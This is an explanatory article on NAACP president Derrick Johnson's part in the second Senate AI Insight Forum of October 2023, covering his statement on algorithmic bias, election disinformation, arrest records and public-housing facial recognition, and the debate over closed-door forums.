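# Derrick Johnson of the NAACP at the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums

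## The Senate AI Insight Forums and when Derrick Johnson took part

Derrick Johnson, president of the American civil rights organisation NAACP, took part in the second Senate AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023. The forums were nine closed meetings that autumn at which outside experts advised US senators on artificial intelligence. The first forum, on 13 September, got far more attention because Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended. Johnson is not among the 22 participants on its published list.

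The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909, campaigns, lobbies and goes to court for the civil rights of Black Americans. It has members across the country. Johnson, a lawyer born in Detroit, led its Mississippi state chapter before he became national president in October 2017. He still held the post on 2 December 2026, when Democracy Now! interviewed him (*NAACP CEO Derrick Johnson*, 2026).

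Johnson spoke to the senators for the NAACP, not for the similarly named NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The Fund began in 1940 as part of the NAACP but is now completely separate, as the NAACP (2023) notes at the foot of its press statements, and has its own president, Janai Nelson. She and Johnson both attended a White House meeting of civil rights leaders in December 2023 at which AI came up, and the White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with Leaders* (2023) lists them separately.

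Johnson had dealt with the technology industry before. In the summer of 2020 the NAACP helped launch Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign that asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook until it did more about hate speech. More than 750 advertisers had joined by 3 July. A few days later members of the coalition met Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and the meeting reportedly went badly.

### Why Schumer wanted forums

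Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he argued that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. At these hearings, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then has five minutes for questions, often on a different subject from the last senator's. Schumer said that Congress had decades of experience with labour or health care but almost none with AI, and that even the experts weren't sure which questions lawmakers should be asking.

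So Schumer proposed bringing developers, executives, scientists, advocates and workers together to argue while senators listened. The aim was "doing years of work in a matter of months". He said in the June speech that committees would still hold hearings and would remain the main drivers of any legislation, although VentureBeat, a technology news site, described the forums as replacing hearings.

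Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, hosted the forums with Chuck Schumer. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In the summer of 2023 they held three briefings for senators, including the first classified briefing for the whole Senate devoted only to AI. They then held the nine forums on six days between September and December.

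After the general opening meeting, the forum on 24 October covered innovation. The two forums on 1 November covered the workforce and "high impact" uses of AI, such as lending and health care. On 8 November, the Senate held one on elections and one on privacy and legal liability. The 29 November forum covered transparency and copyright. The series ended on 6 December with one forum on the risks of AI, including what Schumer called doomsday scenarios, and one on national security. More than 150 experts attended the forums.

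### Who was in each room

The names in the two lists below come from VentureBeat, which published them before the first forum, and from *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which lists them for the second. Some people could fit in more than one row. For example, Miller counts SeedAI as an AI company, and Alondra Nelson had been a White House official before she attended as a scholar.

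| Background | First forum, 13 September 2023 (22 people) | Second forum, 24 October 2023 (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Alex Karp (Palantir), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Elon Musk (X, Tesla), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta); former chief executives Bill Gates (Microsoft) and Eric Schmidt (Google) | Manish Bhatia (Micron), Austin Carson (SeedAI), Patrick Collison (Stripe), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), Sean McClain (AbSci), Evan Smith (Altana Technologies) |
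| Investors | None | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Steve Case (Revolution), John Doerr (Kleiner Perkins) |
| Trade associations | Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association), Charles Rivkin (Motion Picture Association) | None |
| Unions | Liz Shuler (AFL-CIO), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers) | Amanda Ballantyne (AFL-CIO Technology Institute) |
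| Civil rights organisations | Janet Murguía (UnidosUS), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | Derrick Johnson (NAACP) |
| Universities and research institutes | Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley) | Tyler Cowen (George Mason), Jodi Forlizzi (Carnegie Mellon), Alondra Nelson (Institute for Advanced Study), Kofi Nyarko (Morgan State), Rafael Reif (formerly MIT), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown) |
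| Other non-profits | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology) | Ylli Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project), Stella Biderman (EleutherAI), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) |

Twelve of the 22 people at the first forum, in September, were founders or current or former heads of technology companies. That is a little over half, and Miller puts it at around sixty percent. Industry's share fell in October, when companies and their investors together had nine of the 21 seats, and most of those companies were much smaller. Civil rights groups and unions also lost seats, going from five together to two. Academics gained the most, going from one seat to six.

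In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told the September gathering that the Senate needed sceptics from the labour and civil rights communities as well as the people who build AI. Wiley, from a coalition of civil rights groups, and Murguía, from a Latino organisation, represented the civil rights community that day. Johnson was its only representative in October, although several of the academics and non-profit leaders also worked on discrimination. Nelson had led the writing of the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", and Venkatasubramanian had helped to develop it.

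Fewer senators seem to have heard Johnson at the second forum than heard Wiley and Murguía at the first. After the first forum, Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* that over 60 senators had come, while Miller puts the number at more than 65. Nobody published a comparable count for the second, which Miller describes as much quieter. It lasted three hours, half as long as the first. A reporter saw Elizabeth Warren, J.D. Vance and John Hickenlooper among the senators going in.

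Participants spent much of those three hours discussing funding. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer told the Senate the next day that just about everybody in the room had agreed on at least $32 billion of federal spending on AI outside defence. He also reported much discussion of competition with China, and listed racial and gender bias, along with job losses, among the harms that "sustainable" innovation should reduce. Bajraktari, a participant, gave reporters a similar account, citing research funding, a supply of skilled workers (partly through immigration) and safeguards. According to Miller, the main disagreement was over how much regulation would be reasonable. Andreessen had published a manifesto against slowing AI down only a week earlier. Tegmark complained that hardly anyone wanted to discuss the largest risks.

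Johnson's subject at the forums was racial equity, and this account of his part in them uses three terms from that field. *Training data* are the examples from which an AI system learns its patterns. *Algorithmic bias* is systematic error or disadvantage that an automated system produces for one group of people. Training data often lead to such bias. For example, a hiring tool that learns from a company's past decisions can keep preferring the kind of applicant the company used to prefer. A *third-party audit*, which is a test of an AI system by someone independent of the company that makes or uses it, is one way to find this kind of bias.

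### The evidence for the date

The sources for 24 October agree, though some are weaker evidence than others. The day before, VentureBeat's *Over 20 AI leaders including Marc Andreessen will appear* listed Johnson among the upcoming speakers, which shows only that the organisers expected him. Johnson's written *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023) gives the forum's date and location, the Russell Senate Office Building, and opens by thanking Schumer for the chance to meet. But people write such statements beforehand, and a statement can be published online even if its author did not attend.

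Reports published after the meeting began are better evidence. FedScoop's 2023 news report *Sen. Chuck Schumer's second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* names Johnson among the attendees. Senator Chuck Schumer's office published a list of statements "made at the forum" by 18 of the 21 participants, including Johnson, in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The NAACP, which knew where its president had been the week before, wrote in a 30 October press statement welcoming President Biden's executive order on AI that Johnson had "most recently" joined Schumer's AI forum on Capitol Hill. It is harder to establish what he said aloud, since neither FedScoop nor Miller quotes him.

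The list of 22 names for the 13 September forum came out before the meeting, so a guest could in principle have joined later. Schumer's press office had begun to release names by 30 August, when Edgerton (2023) reported some of them in *Bill Gates, CEOs of IBM and Palantir to Join Schumer’s AI Forum*. The official record is the appendix to the Senate AI roadmap, the policy recommendations that the four hosts published in May 2024. It lists 31 names for this first forum.

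Johnson is not among the extra nine either. They are Aza Raskin, Brad Smith, Karyn Temple, Kent Walker, Laura MacCleery, Nick Clegg, Patrik Gayer, Shyam Sankar and Ylli Bajraktari, and all came from organisations that already had someone on the shorter list. Smith is the president of Microsoft, for example, and MacCleery worked for Murguía at UnidosUS. The hosts' staff therefore recorded even the colleagues who came with the main guests, so it would be odd for them to leave out the president of the NAACP.

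The appendix lists five people who attended more than one forum, although Miller writes that only two speakers did. Schmidt, Karp and Fanning attended the first and the last, Ballantyne attended the second and the eighth, and Bajraktari is the only person listed for both 13 September and 24 October. Johnson is listed once, under 24 October, with a link to his statement.

No known source says that Johnson attended the forum on 13 September. Senator Todd Young's office, in *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023), named Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Huang and Altman but described the other participants only as leaders in defence, research, education and civil society, which could include almost anyone. The meeting was closed, so there is no public recording to check the lists against, and his absence is an inference from the records, though a fairly safe one. The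 NAACP's own statement also suggests that he was absent. Most of it was about Biden's order, but one paragraph described the organisation's work on AI without mentioning the September meeting, which would have been natural to include there.

Wiley attended the forum on 13 September 2023, Johnson the one on 24 October, and Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the one on elections on 8 November. The dates are easy to mix up because TheGrio's *Senator Schumer rings the alarm about harms of AI for Black voters* names all three as participants in "the forum" and gives no dates. The article reports a November 2023 briefing on AI, where Schumer told reporters from Black news outlets that he had made sure a sizable number of leaders could speak up for the rights of Black Americans.

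## What Johnson told the senators about bias, voting and policing

In his written statement for the forum, Johnson asked for federal oversight of AI because he did not think technology companies would police themselves. He wrote that the last 40 years had shown that they have "little incentive to regulate their market behavior". He saw particular dangers for Black Americans in economic progress, voting rights and criminal justice.

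Johnson acknowledged that technology had brought opportunity and convenience, that AI can help police by processing large volumes of data quickly, and that it might even make criminal justice fairer. His concern was who benefits and who suffers from the mistakes. Biased training data can lead AI systems to repeat past discrimination, and the systems are so hard to understand that people they harm will struggle to challenge the results. A company that loses little when its system discriminates has little reason to look for the problem, so Johnson thought the government must require it to.

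Johnson made the same case publicly two days later in *What the NAACP wants Washington to do about AI* (2023), a 16-minute POLITICO Tech interview with host Steven Overly. He argued that Washington must force technology companies to put people over profits.

The statement gives no examples from those 40 years, but one appears in *Rental Housing* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It describes how Facebook's parent company, Meta, let advertisers hide housing advertisements from men or from women. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Meta with discrimination in 2019. The Justice Department sued in 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms used race, religion and other traits to determine who would see an advertisement. In the settlement, Meta agreed to drop one of its targeting tools and build a new system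 to reduce racial disparities.

This fits Johnson's premise that companies need outside pressure. It is weaker evidence that new laws are necessary, since the government brought the case under the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

### Economic progress and bias audits

Johnson called his first area economic progress, but he wrote about bias in AI systems in general and did not mention hiring, lending or wages. He wanted training data to represent the full range of human experience, and companies to be open about their data, algorithms and possible sources of bias. He also asked for more diverse development teams, testing throughout development, a way to hold companies accountable for harm, and regular audits with third-party verification.

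Better data would help with some kinds of bias more than others. A facial recognition system trained on few Black faces will probably improve with more of them. But adding Black applicants to a hiring tool's data would not help if the company had rejected most of them. *Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans*, a paper by Djanegara, Zhang and colleagues for the Congressional Black Caucus, points out that racial bias can enter at any stage, from choosing a problem to using the finished system. It argues that neither better data nor a more diverse workforce is enough to remove that bias. This objection applies only partly to Johnson's list because he also asked for audits, which can catch bias in a system's results wherever it came from.

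New York City began requiring audits like these in July 2023, three months before he spoke. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each race and gender group, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the highest share it selects from any group. If a tool selects 40% of white applicants, the highest share for any group, and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75.

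*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. That looks very low for a city of New York's size, but it's hard to say how many employers were breaking the law without knowing how many used a tool it covers.

The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among his reasons. The city agency has promised to adopt most of his recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

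The rules also leave auditors largely to work out for themselves how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the New York law as a case study. The rules call for "historical data" from a tool's actual use, but in some circumstances these data can come from other employers, whose applicants may be quite different. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise further problems with the reliability of the data and with which demographic groups the audits include. They work for an auditing firm, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but they had also studied the audits that employers published.

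This suggests that Johnson's proposal would need clear rules on what an auditor has to examine and an agency to check whether companies comply, though audits may still be able to find bias.

### Voting rights

In his second area, Johnson wrote about *disinformation*, false information that people spread on purpose, and *misinformation*, which they spread without that intent. He wrote that in the 2022 elections, four kinds of false or misleading messages targeted Black Americans, and Black women in particular. Some gave wrong voting locations or dates, or made up identification requirements, to keep Black people from voting. Some attacked prominent Black politicians and activists. Others misrepresented policies and candidates to divide Black communities, and some played on racial hostility and urged violence against Black people who took part in elections.

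Most people had not yet used generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, during the 2022 campaigns. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three weeks after the elections. Johnson wrote that generative AI had the "potential" to damage trust in elections and disenfranchise voters, but he didn't blame the 2022 campaigns on it. He added that such damage would be especially harmful to Black Americans because of the barriers they have historically faced. Djanegara and colleagues similarly wrote that people find it increasingly hard to tell AI-generated content from real content, and that Black Americans and other marginalised communities suffer most from the loss of trust.

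Johnson's claim about AI and voting is a forecast, and he gave no figures or sources for his description of 2022. He did not estimate how many people saw the messages or say whether anyone stayed home because of them. To fully test the forecast against the 2024 and 2026 elections, researchers would have to establish whether AI produced the messages, whether their makers aimed them at Black voters, and whether they affected whether or how people voted. Counting AI fakes would address only the first question.

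Johnson wanted to teach people to recognise false information, to hold social media companies accountable for spreading it, and to have community leaders provide accurate information and encourage people to take part. He also wanted laws against disinformation that would protect freedom of speech, and a say in AI policy for the communities it affects.

The laws would be the hardest part. Anyone can check whether an election date is false, and a ban on false dates would barely restrict political debate. Distinguishing a misleading claim about a candidate from ordinary campaigning is much harder, and Johnson did not propose how to do it. Teaching and community work avoid this problem because they don't restrict anyone's speech, but they leave much of the work to the targeted communities.

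### Criminal justice and arrest records

Johnson gave two examples of how AI could harm Black Americans in criminal justice. The first was the FBI's fingerprint database, which employers and others rely on for background checks. He wrote that it includes people who were arrested but "fails to correct for dismissals, exonerations, and persons actually convicted". He added that Black men are overrepresented in it because police have concentrated on Black communities.

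He overstated the first point, since the records do include many outcomes, but the gaps are large. *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022* (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024) collected figures from the state agencies that keep criminal records. On average, 73% of the arrests in state databases had a final outcome on record, such as a conviction or a dismissal, and the average was 65% for arrests in the past five years. States varied widely, with outcomes on record for 98% of arrests in Iowa but 27% in Louisiana.

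The 73% average may be too high, because thirty states count an arrest as complete once they have any final outcome for it, even if the person faced several charges. Twenty-seven states also had a combined backlog of more than 4.2 million court outcomes to process. However, the average had risen from 69% in 2020, according to the previous survey by SEARCH, the consortium that Goggins and DeBacco work for. They advise caution when comparing surveys.

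These are state figures, but Johnson was writing about the FBI. Goggins and DeBacco note that the FBI's copies of state records are sometimes less complete than the originals. CDIA (2024), a trade association for the consumer data industry, estimates that about 30% of the FBI's arrest records lack an outcome. Its members include companies that sell background checks, so it has a reason to criticize the FBI's, but its estimate is close to the state figure of 27%.

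The gaps matter to many people looking for work. In 2022, states processed about 24 million fingerprint records, 15.5 million of them for employment, licensing and other purposes outside criminal justice.

An invented example shows how arrest records can lead to bias. Two groups each have 10,000 people, 200 of whom have been convicted of a crime. Police arrest 600 people in Group A and 300 in Group B, perhaps because they patrol Group A's neighbourhoods more heavily. A background-check tool that flags everyone who has been arrested therefore flags 400 people without a conviction in Group A and 100 in Group B, although the groups' conviction rates are the same.

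Better records would reduce the harm but not the disparity. Suppose the tool now ignores every arrest it knows ended without a conviction, and 27% of outcomes are missing in both groups, as in the state databases. It would still flag 108 unconvicted people in Group A and 27 in Group B. Both numbers are much lower, but the ratio is still four to one, and the disparity would disappear only if the records were complete.

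Johnson's point about over-policing goes further than this example, which assumes that both groups have the same number of convictions. If police patrol one area more heavily and catch more offences that would go unnoticed elsewhere, that area will have more convictions, and a tool that counts only convictions will still rate its residents as riskier. Johnson had earlier asked for representative data, but Black men are not missing from arrest records, so more records of the same kind would not help.

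Goggins and DeBacco do not break their figures down by race, so they can't confirm that Black men are overrepresented. But advocacy groups told GAO that Black and Hispanic people are overrepresented in the criminal justice system, and that tools rejecting anyone with a criminal record may therefore affect them more.

Incomplete records do not always hurt the person arrested, because some of the missing outcomes are convictions. The DoD Inspector General (2017), who audits the US military, found that the services had failed to submit 31% of the 2,502 final outcome reports they were required to send the FBI, and 24% of the fingerprint cards. The inspector general warned that such gaps can let people buy guns when the law prohibits it. Police and civil rights groups therefore both have reasons to want complete records.

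Johnson did not name an AI system that uses the FBI's records. The closest real cases in GAO's study involve tools that landlords use to screen tenants, some of which use machine learning. In 2020 the government sued one screening company, AppFolio, for allegedly using incorrect and obsolete arrest and eviction records, and AppFolio agreed to pay a fine and improve its procedures. The problem seems common. Between January 2019 and September 2022, the federal consumer protection bureau received about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening, and about 17,200 of them concerned inaccurate information.

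### Facial recognition in public housing

As his second example, Johnson wrote that local housing authorities were using facial recognition to identify and monitor public housing residents' visitors. He argued that people should not lose their right to privacy because they live in public housing, when people with higher incomes keep theirs.

Researchers at the University of Michigan (2024) describe much the same practice. Some housing authorities scan the faces of people entering a building, to let residents in and to spot anyone they have barred. They usually install the cameras without residents' knowledge or consent.

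Johnson correctly credited HUD with working on the problem, but the department had done fairly little. In April 2023 it stopped housing authorities from spending one type of safety grant on facial recognition. The next month, the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2023) published a letter urging HUD to prohibit the technology for surveillance in all public and HUD-assisted housing. HUD did not go that far. In September a senior HUD official, Monocchio (2023), wrote to housing authorities and asked them to balance security against privacy. He acknowledged "verified instances" in which authorities had monitored residents too closely and punished them, but did not mention facial recognition by name.

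Six months after the forum, HUD told the US Commission on Civil Rights that it had no regulations specifically on facial recognition and kept no list of the housing authorities that used it (*Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development*, 2024). Authorities could still buy the technology with other HUD grants.

GAO interviewed officials at ten housing authorities. All ten said that facial recognition can make buildings safer and that they would benefit from more guidance. Six were unsure how to obtain residents' consent, and some asked whether putting up a sign was enough. HUD told GAO that it had no plans to write further guidance, partly because it wanted to leave housing authorities free to decide.

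HUD later changed its position and said in December 2025 that it would issue guidance on permitted uses, consent, data management and accuracy. It gave no date, and GAO lists its recommendation as still open. In April 2025, three Democratic representatives reintroduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, which would ban facial recognition in most federally funded public housing. PolicySoup's *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* shows the bill still in committee. The federal rules in 2026 therefore seem much the same as when Johnson wrote his statement.

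Johnson objected to the technology because of the loss of privacy, while the bill's sponsors object to its errors. The lead sponsor's office calls it "too inaccurate and too defective" (Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke, 2025), and advocacy groups told GAO that it makes more mistakes with Black women in particular. Johnson's argument may last longer, because greater accuracy would weaken Clarke's objection but make the cameras better at tracking visitors.

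Privacy disputes can also arise over what happens to the recordings. In 2026 public housing tenants in New York sued the city's police and housing authority, alleging that they used an internet program to give police covert access to surveillance cameras. The police call the arrangement a vital crime-fighting tool. City Limits' *NYCHA Tenants Sue Over Police Access to Surveillance Cameras* (2026) describes the suit as being about access to the cameras rather than facial recognition. But sharing data with police is one of the subjects GAO found missing from HUD's 2023 letter.

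### What Johnson left open

Johnson did not name a bill for the senators to pass or an agency to enforce the standards he wanted, though a short statement for a three-hour meeting may not have been the place for either. The choice of agency matters, since in rental housing alone GAO lists four federal agencies that enforce the relevant laws. These agencies generally have no direct role in monitoring the technology and mostly act after something has gone wrong.

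He also did not say how to measure bias, and an auditor could reach almost opposite conclusions about the same tool depending on the measure used. The invented background-check tool clears 94% of Group A and 97% of Group B. By New York's method, Group A's impact ratio is 94 divided by 97, or about 0.97, which is very close to equal treatment. Yet the tool wrongly flags four times as many unconvicted people in Group A as in Group B.

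## The dispute over holding the forums behind closed doors

The hosts kept the press and the public out of the forums, and senators from both parties objected. If a senator asked Johnson at the second forum which agency he had in mind or how an auditor should measure bias, there is no public record of it. At an ordinary committee hearing, a transcript would have preserved his answer.

### How a session ran

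The first forum had two three-hour sessions with a lunch break. Seddiq reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that the plan was for Schumer to moderate the morning and Rounds the afternoon, when some executives would send deputies. According to Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and the two senators then led a discussion.

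Other senators could listen but could not speak or ask questions. The schedule, which the news site Axios obtained, described the forums as a dialogue between experts rather than a hearing. The rule surprised some senators. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told Raw Story that it might be there so that some guests "would not get challenged".

The second forum was half as long as the first. Participants told VentureBeat that about 20 senators and 60 staff members came for at least part of it. If the 21 participants had shared the time equally, each would have had less than nine minutes, compared with about 16 at the first forum. It isn't clear whether the ban on questions still applied. In Lazzaro (2023), *2023's most pleasant surprise*, software executive Mike Capps praised the senators' questions at the seventh forum, but those questions may have come from the hosts.

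At the fourth forum, 16 people had only two hours to discuss subjects that included lending, health care and facial recognition. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, told Miller that she ran out of time to return to how banks' algorithms treat communities of colour unfairly.

After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that later ones could be open to the public (Axios, 2023), but all nine were closed.

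The public could still learn a fair amount about the second forum. Schumer's office published statements by most of the participants, and several people described the discussion to reporters. Tegmark told Axios (2023) that when he raised superintelligent AI, another participant, whom the article does not identify, called him out by name and said they shouldn't talk about it. The public record therefore includes most participants' prepared positions but only parts of the discussion, as described by those who chose to talk.

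### The case for closed doors

Rounds said the hosts had closed the first meeting so that technology leaders would speak "perhaps a little more freely", according to Fox News' *Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation*. Afterwards, Schumer said the participants had talked to each other "unvarnished". He also compared the process to the one behind the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip manufacturing, as Confino (2023) reported in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*.

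Capps thought closed doors improved the senators' behaviour too. With no cameras, nobody was trying to score partisan points for television, and the senators who came were the ones who wanted to learn.

Senator Lummis did learn something from the first forum, though she might have learned just as much with reporters in the room. She had missed all three summer briefings and expected little, but she left with a notebook full of notes. She told Raw Story that the need for AI audits and the idea that algorithms can reinforce discrimination ("how could an algorithm do that?") were new to her. Both were central to the statement Johnson brought six weeks later.

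There is less evidence that the executives spoke frankly. IBM gave reporters a preview of Arvind Krishna's remarks, which opposed a licensing system for AI, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). Attendees said he then opposed licensing in the room. Zuckerberg's prepared remarks also reached reporters, and Confino found that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. This does not rule out franker exchanges, since anyone who said something unguarded would have had little reason to repeat it outside.

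Young told VentureBeat that committees would stay "in the driver's seat" on legislation, as Schumer had promised in June. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum* that committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI by early September. Leaving legislation to committees is a reasonable answer to the fear that senators would write laws in secret, but it is less reassuring about company influence, because early advice can shape which problems the committees take up.

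### The objections

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and called it a "terrible precedent". She said she did not understand why the hosts had barred the press, but she was at least as angry that she couldn't ask questions. The day before, she had called for an investigation into whether Musk's company SpaceX had limited the Ukrainian military's access to its Starlink satellites. Musk attended the forum, but she could not question him about it. She also complained that senators could not test their views on each other, which they would have to do to agree on a bill.

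Before the meeting, Warren told Seddiq that it would let the technology industry lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them". That was an exaggeration, because union leaders and civil rights advocates were there to push back. But the closed doors made it hard for outsiders to judge how much they did.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him comparing the event to "a giant cocktail party" for big technology companies. He thought executives would use it to tell Congress how to help them make money, and he wanted them to testify under oath, or at least in public. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had led a public hearing on AI the day before, and its full transcript is publicly available.

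The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, had objected even earlier, in a June 2023 letter to Schumer. The letter concerned closed briefings that senators had already received, not the forums. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," the Center wrote, in a passage that VentureBeat quoted. It said that if senators had found risks in the use of AI, they should record them and make them public. The same argument applies to the forums, where senators heard behind closed doors about risks to the public.

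Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who later attended the same forum as Johnson, told VentureBeat before the first forum that people can be more direct behind closed doors, where they don't have to stick to public talking points, but that "there's no accountability for what's said." Whether the directness is worth the lost accountability probably depends on the speaker. A researcher may need privacy to admit being unsure, and the public loses little by it. The public loses more when an executive assures senators that a product is safe, because outside experts cannot check the claim and nobody can hold the company to it later.

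### Who got an invitation

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, found the first forum helpful but told reporters that she didn't understand why it was closed. Whether the public could watch was a separate question from who was invited. Technology executives would still have filled most of the seats at the first forum if it had been televised, and the second forum was just as closed even though it had a smaller share of company guests.

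Much of the criticism in September was about the invitations. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and told Jalonick and O'Brien that she found it hard to see such a group representing the public. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had written that this was the group to invite if your staff wanted pictures with AI celebrities. The campaign group Fight for the Future wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organisations. Even Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who attended, wrote beforehand that the list might not be "the most representative and inclusive".

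Schumer replied that the group was balanced and diverse. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias and was the only academic there, gave him some support. She said that the organisers had taken "a lot of care" over balance, and that what mattered now was which voices senators would listen to.

The balance between industry and other groups improved after the first forum. Miller counted 108 participants in the first six forums, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from academia. Industry's share was about 41%, compared with more than half at the first forum. The ninth forum, on national security, was less balanced, with only two civil society groups and one union among 21 participants.

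These counts leave out the size of the audience. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who spoke at the fourth forum, was glad that later guest lists were more diverse but unhappy that the first forum, "perhaps the most visible", had not been balanced. More than 60 senators attended the first forum. Johnson and the six academics at the second had about a third of that audience, if participants' estimate is right.

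### What civil rights participants said

Maya Wiley and Janet Murguía, the two civil rights leaders at the first forum, both treated it as an opportunity. Wiley told Seddiq beforehand that the technology sector could not set safeguards without the people "on the receiving end", and that the forum could bring the two groups together. She described the meeting on a podcast two days after it took place. In the summary in *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, Haddad (2023) calls her one of only four advocates there. That count matches the published list if the three union leaders and Raji are excluded.

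Murguía had told Axios that organisations like hers were too often brought in after others had finished designing or writing something. In her written statement, she called the forum "an important first step" but warned that Congress could not expect different results if it kept relying on the same small group of people. She wrote that consultation with affected communities was "just not happening", although federal guidelines called for it, and that a new law should require companies to involve those communities from the start (Murguía (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Murguía*). Her complaint was about who takes part in decisions, and she did not ask for the forum to be public.

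After the second forum, Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that the mood had been positive but that the lack of a forum focused on civil rights "continues to be a problem". The hosts never held a separate forum on civil rights, but discrimination law was among the topics of the fourth forum, and Miller describes the fifth, on elections, as largely about risks to civil rights and civic participation.

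Johnson's view of the closed format is unknown. His written statement does not criticise it, and no public remark by him on the subject has come to light. He thanked Schumer for the invitation, as guests usually do, which is little evidence of whether he would have preferred an open meeting. He asked that communities affected by AI be included in decisions about it. Like Murguía's request, this concerns who takes part and is compatible with either open or closed meetings.

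The NAACP had taken a position on who was invited to the forums, but not on holding them in private. A week before Johnson's forum, it joined dozens of other organisations in welcoming the inclusion of some civil society representatives in the first forum. The organisations hoped later forums would draw on the communities AI affects most.

### Did secrecy change anything?

A researcher could test whether closed doors made people franker only by comparing what the same person said in private and in public about the same subject. The public statements are often available. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate committee in May 2023, and The Leadership Conference lists testimony on AI and elections that Wiley gave to another committee two weeks after the first forum.

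It is hard to establish what participants said in private. Their published statements can't show this, because they knew that others might read them. Detailed notes might, and Capps saw around 80 congressional staff members writing intently at the seventh forum. The hosts' argument would look much stronger if those notes showed executives admitting to risks that they played down in public, but if they contained only the usual talking points, then excluding the public achieved very little.

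It would be harder to show that secrecy changed what senators decided. If a company made a request at a forum but left it out of its published statement, and the request then appeared in a draft of the Senate AI roadmap, that would suggest private influence. But the company's lobbyists could have made the same request in a senator's office. Schumer had suggested he might open some of the nine forums, which would have allowed a better comparison.

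## What became of Johnson's requests

At the second forum, Johnson's requests competed for attention with federal funding for AI. By December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law aimed at racial discrimination by AI systems, and much of the debate had shifted to whether states could keep their own AI laws.

### The case for innovation first

The investors at the forum argued that delaying useful AI also harms the country. *Written Statement by John Doerr* (2023) describes a tool that finds lung tumours with 94% accuracy before they show up on a scan, and software that saves 102 minutes in stroke care. Andreessen had argued more bluntly in his manifesto that people would die if AI were slowed down. Doerr also warned that China was catching up. The United States had twice as many venture capital deals as China in 2022, but only 1.3 times as many in the first half of 2023.

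In *Written Statement by Steve Case*, Case (2023), a co-founder of the internet company AOL, worried more about who would control AI. He feared that alarm about its risks would lead Congress to entrust it to a few large companies, or to restrict open-source AI, which anyone can adapt. Either would shut out the small companies that he thinks drive American innovation. But he didn't oppose all regulation. He credited the growth of the internet partly to a court order that broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T and to a rule that made phone companies open their networks to competitors.

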